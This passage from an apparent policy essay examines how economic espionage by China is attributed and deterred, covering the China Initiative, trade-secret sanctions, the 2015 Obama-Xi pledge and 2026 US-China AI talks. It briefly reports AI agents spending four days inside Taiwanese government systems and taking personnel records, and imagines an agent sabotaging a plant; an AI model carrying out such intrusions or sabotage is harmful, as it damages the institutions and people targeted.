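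*(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 93 percent*

If agents enable a quarter of criminal groups to do the same thing, the chance falls to 33 percent. The investigator can then infer much less from the skill, even though nothing about the state has changed.

In *Dark models*, Lee (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes an intrusion in July 2026 in which up to eight agents spent four days in Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company that analysed the attack could not tell which AI model the agents ran on, and Taiwan's digital ministry did not say who was responsible. Lee also notes that the companies that make Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. Investigators therefore have no equivalent of Anthropic's reports for those models.

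Even when hackers use AI, investigators can still look for evidence of who wanted the stolen material, who received it and who paid. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains that a hacking contractor had used, and identified the company in Nanjing for which the group worked. The company's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. A client list is better evidence of a state's role than the hackers' skill, however skilled they are. If hackers use a commercial model, its developer's records may also help.

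The Nanjing case also shows how slow this work is. The contractor had been operating since May 2018, and the United States took eight years to seize the domains. Courts cannot act fast enough to stop an operation that lasts four days.

### The China Initiative

Between 2018 and 2022 the United States tried to curb economic espionage by prosecuting more cases. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to focus on trade secret theft and other espionage by China.

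It had some successes, including the convictions of Xu Yanjun, for targeting GE Aviation, and Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola and then Eastman Chemical. According to ITIF, You took the formulas for coatings that line food and drink cans, which several companies had spent about $120 million developing. She and a Chinese partner received millions of dollars in Chinese government grants to set up a competing business. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in April 2021. Her case is stronger evidence of state benefit than Ding's, because the state money was part of the plan.

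Many other cases had little to do with theft. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the China Initiative and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors accused several university scientists of hiding Chinese affiliations or funding. They did not charge Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, or Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with stealing anything. A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021 after a jury could not agree on a verdict, and prosecutors dropped their case against Chen four months later.

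The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that he had found no evidence that bias had driven the prosecutions, but that the programme had created a damaging impression of bias. He replaced the programme with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

At the June 2026 hearing, John Yang, head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, said that most of the cases involved paperwork errors and no espionage charge. He wants investigators to act on evidence of what people did, not on their ancestry. He also praised new standard disclosure forms, because scientists had faced a patchwork of rules that many did not understand. Defenders reply that the threat comes mostly from one country. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites a Justice Department figure that China was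 the alleged beneficiary in roughly four out of five economic espionage prosecutions. Shedd told the committee that the White House and the department should push for more prosecutions, and said "this isn't about profiling".

Yang and Shedd both want cases built on evidence of what people did. They disagree about whether a programme named after one country will stick to that evidence when its leaders press for cases. The Initiative's record supports Yang's doubts. An official under pressure to produce China cases will find it much easier to prove that a professor's grant form was faulty than to prove a theft.

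There is no good evidence that the Initiative reduced theft. It may also have caused the United States to lose some of the knowledge it was trying to protect. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, said that 38 percent of the top AI researchers in the country are of Chinese origin. Scientists who leave because they feel under suspicion can legally take their practical knowledge with them, which is the kind spies find hardest to steal.

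### Sanctions without a trial

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which President Biden signed in January 2023, lets the US government punish people its courts cannot reach. It requires the president to report to Congress on foreign parties that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, where the theft threatens national security or the economy. The president must then choose penalties from a list that includes freezing assets and blocking exports, or waive them. The penalties can extend to a company's chief executive and directors.

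Officials first used the Act in February 2026, more than three years after it became law, to sanction the Russian broker that bought hacking tools from Peter Williams. In October they used it against Linwei Ding's network. Steptoe sees the first sanctions as part of a wider shift towards treating trade secret theft as a national security matter.

Sanctions do not require officials to prove a thief's intentions to a jury, and they can target the company that uses the stolen knowledge. Agents make it cheaper to copy files, but the factory that needs them is expensive and hard to move, and its owner may want American customers, parts or bank accounts. Sanctioning the owner could therefore lower the value of every theft made for its benefit.

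A company that sells only at home has much less to lose from sanctions. Kao and Tadepalli found no clear rise in Chinese exports after successful thefts, so many of the companies that benefited may sell only at home. The Russian broker was already openly selling to its own government. Officials must still work out who benefited from a theft, and a mistake is harder to correct than in a criminal trial, where the accused can challenge the evidence before being punished.

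Nobody has yet shown that the sanctions changed anyone's behaviour, and the second round is less than two months old. Investors in China may now scrutinise a founder who arrives with a suspiciously complete design, or they may simply avoid founders with American links.

### The 2015 pledge

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The agreement is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether a promise can reduce economic espionage, because there are counts of intrusions from before and after it.

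FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, recorded 60 network compromises by suspected Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016. But the decline began around the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought several things had contributed, including Xi's reorganisation of the army, wide publicity about Chinese hacking and unusually firm American action. The United States had indicted five Chinese army officers in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 officials let it be known that they were considering sanctions. The pledge may have been another result of that pressure, not a separate cause of the decline. The hackers may also only have become stealthier, as Adam Segal warned.

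The pledge banned theft for commercial advantage but not ordinary spying on governments. If China kept its word, intrusions at companies should have fallen while those at ministries continued. Counting the two separately would test compliance better than the headline count, which combines them.

The theft continued after the agreement, which ITIF calls naive. The Cloud Hopper campaign against service providers was running by 2016. In 2021 American prosecutors charged people linked to the Ministry of State Security's Hainan office over hacking that lasted from 2011 to 2018, including the years after the agreement. Their targets included an airline and an aircraft servicing company. This fits the idea that some of the work moved from the army to the ministry, whose hackers were harder to spot.

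Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China was well outside the bounds of its 2015 agreement with the United States, but that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since it was signed. Joyce had access to more evidence than FireEye could get from its clients, and he had no reason to flatter China. Exposure, indictments, the threat of sanctions and Xi's own reforms probably combined to reduce the most conspicuous hacking for a few years. It is impossible to tell how much the promise itself added.

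A pledge like the one made in 2015 would be harder to monitor now. At that time, an American official could confront Beijing about an intrusion by a known army unit and call it a broken promise. If criminals and students can run comparable campaigns, Beijing can more plausibly say that it does not know who was responsible. The wording of the 2015 pledge also does not cover insiders who carry out files by hand, and a government that merely knows about distillation by its AI companies may not be "knowingly supporting" it.

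### The AI talks of 2026

The United States and China have since begun to talk about AI itself. Axios reported in September 2026 that Washington had announced a regular dialogue between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay "always under human control". According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

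Economic espionage does not appear in the reported terms of either meeting. Washington has dealt with it separately. American intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in the same month that the dialogue was announced, and the sanctions on Ding's network followed in October. No commitment on theft has been published, so there is no effect to measure yet.

The incident channel might still help with sabotage, where a government has to decide quickly whether to retaliate. When refrigerators failed across France in October, suspicion fell on Russia before the French government blamed Iran. If an agent damaged an American plant and the first clues pointed to China, a working line to Beijing would at least let American officials hear China's answer before they acted, though they would still have to decide whether to believe it.
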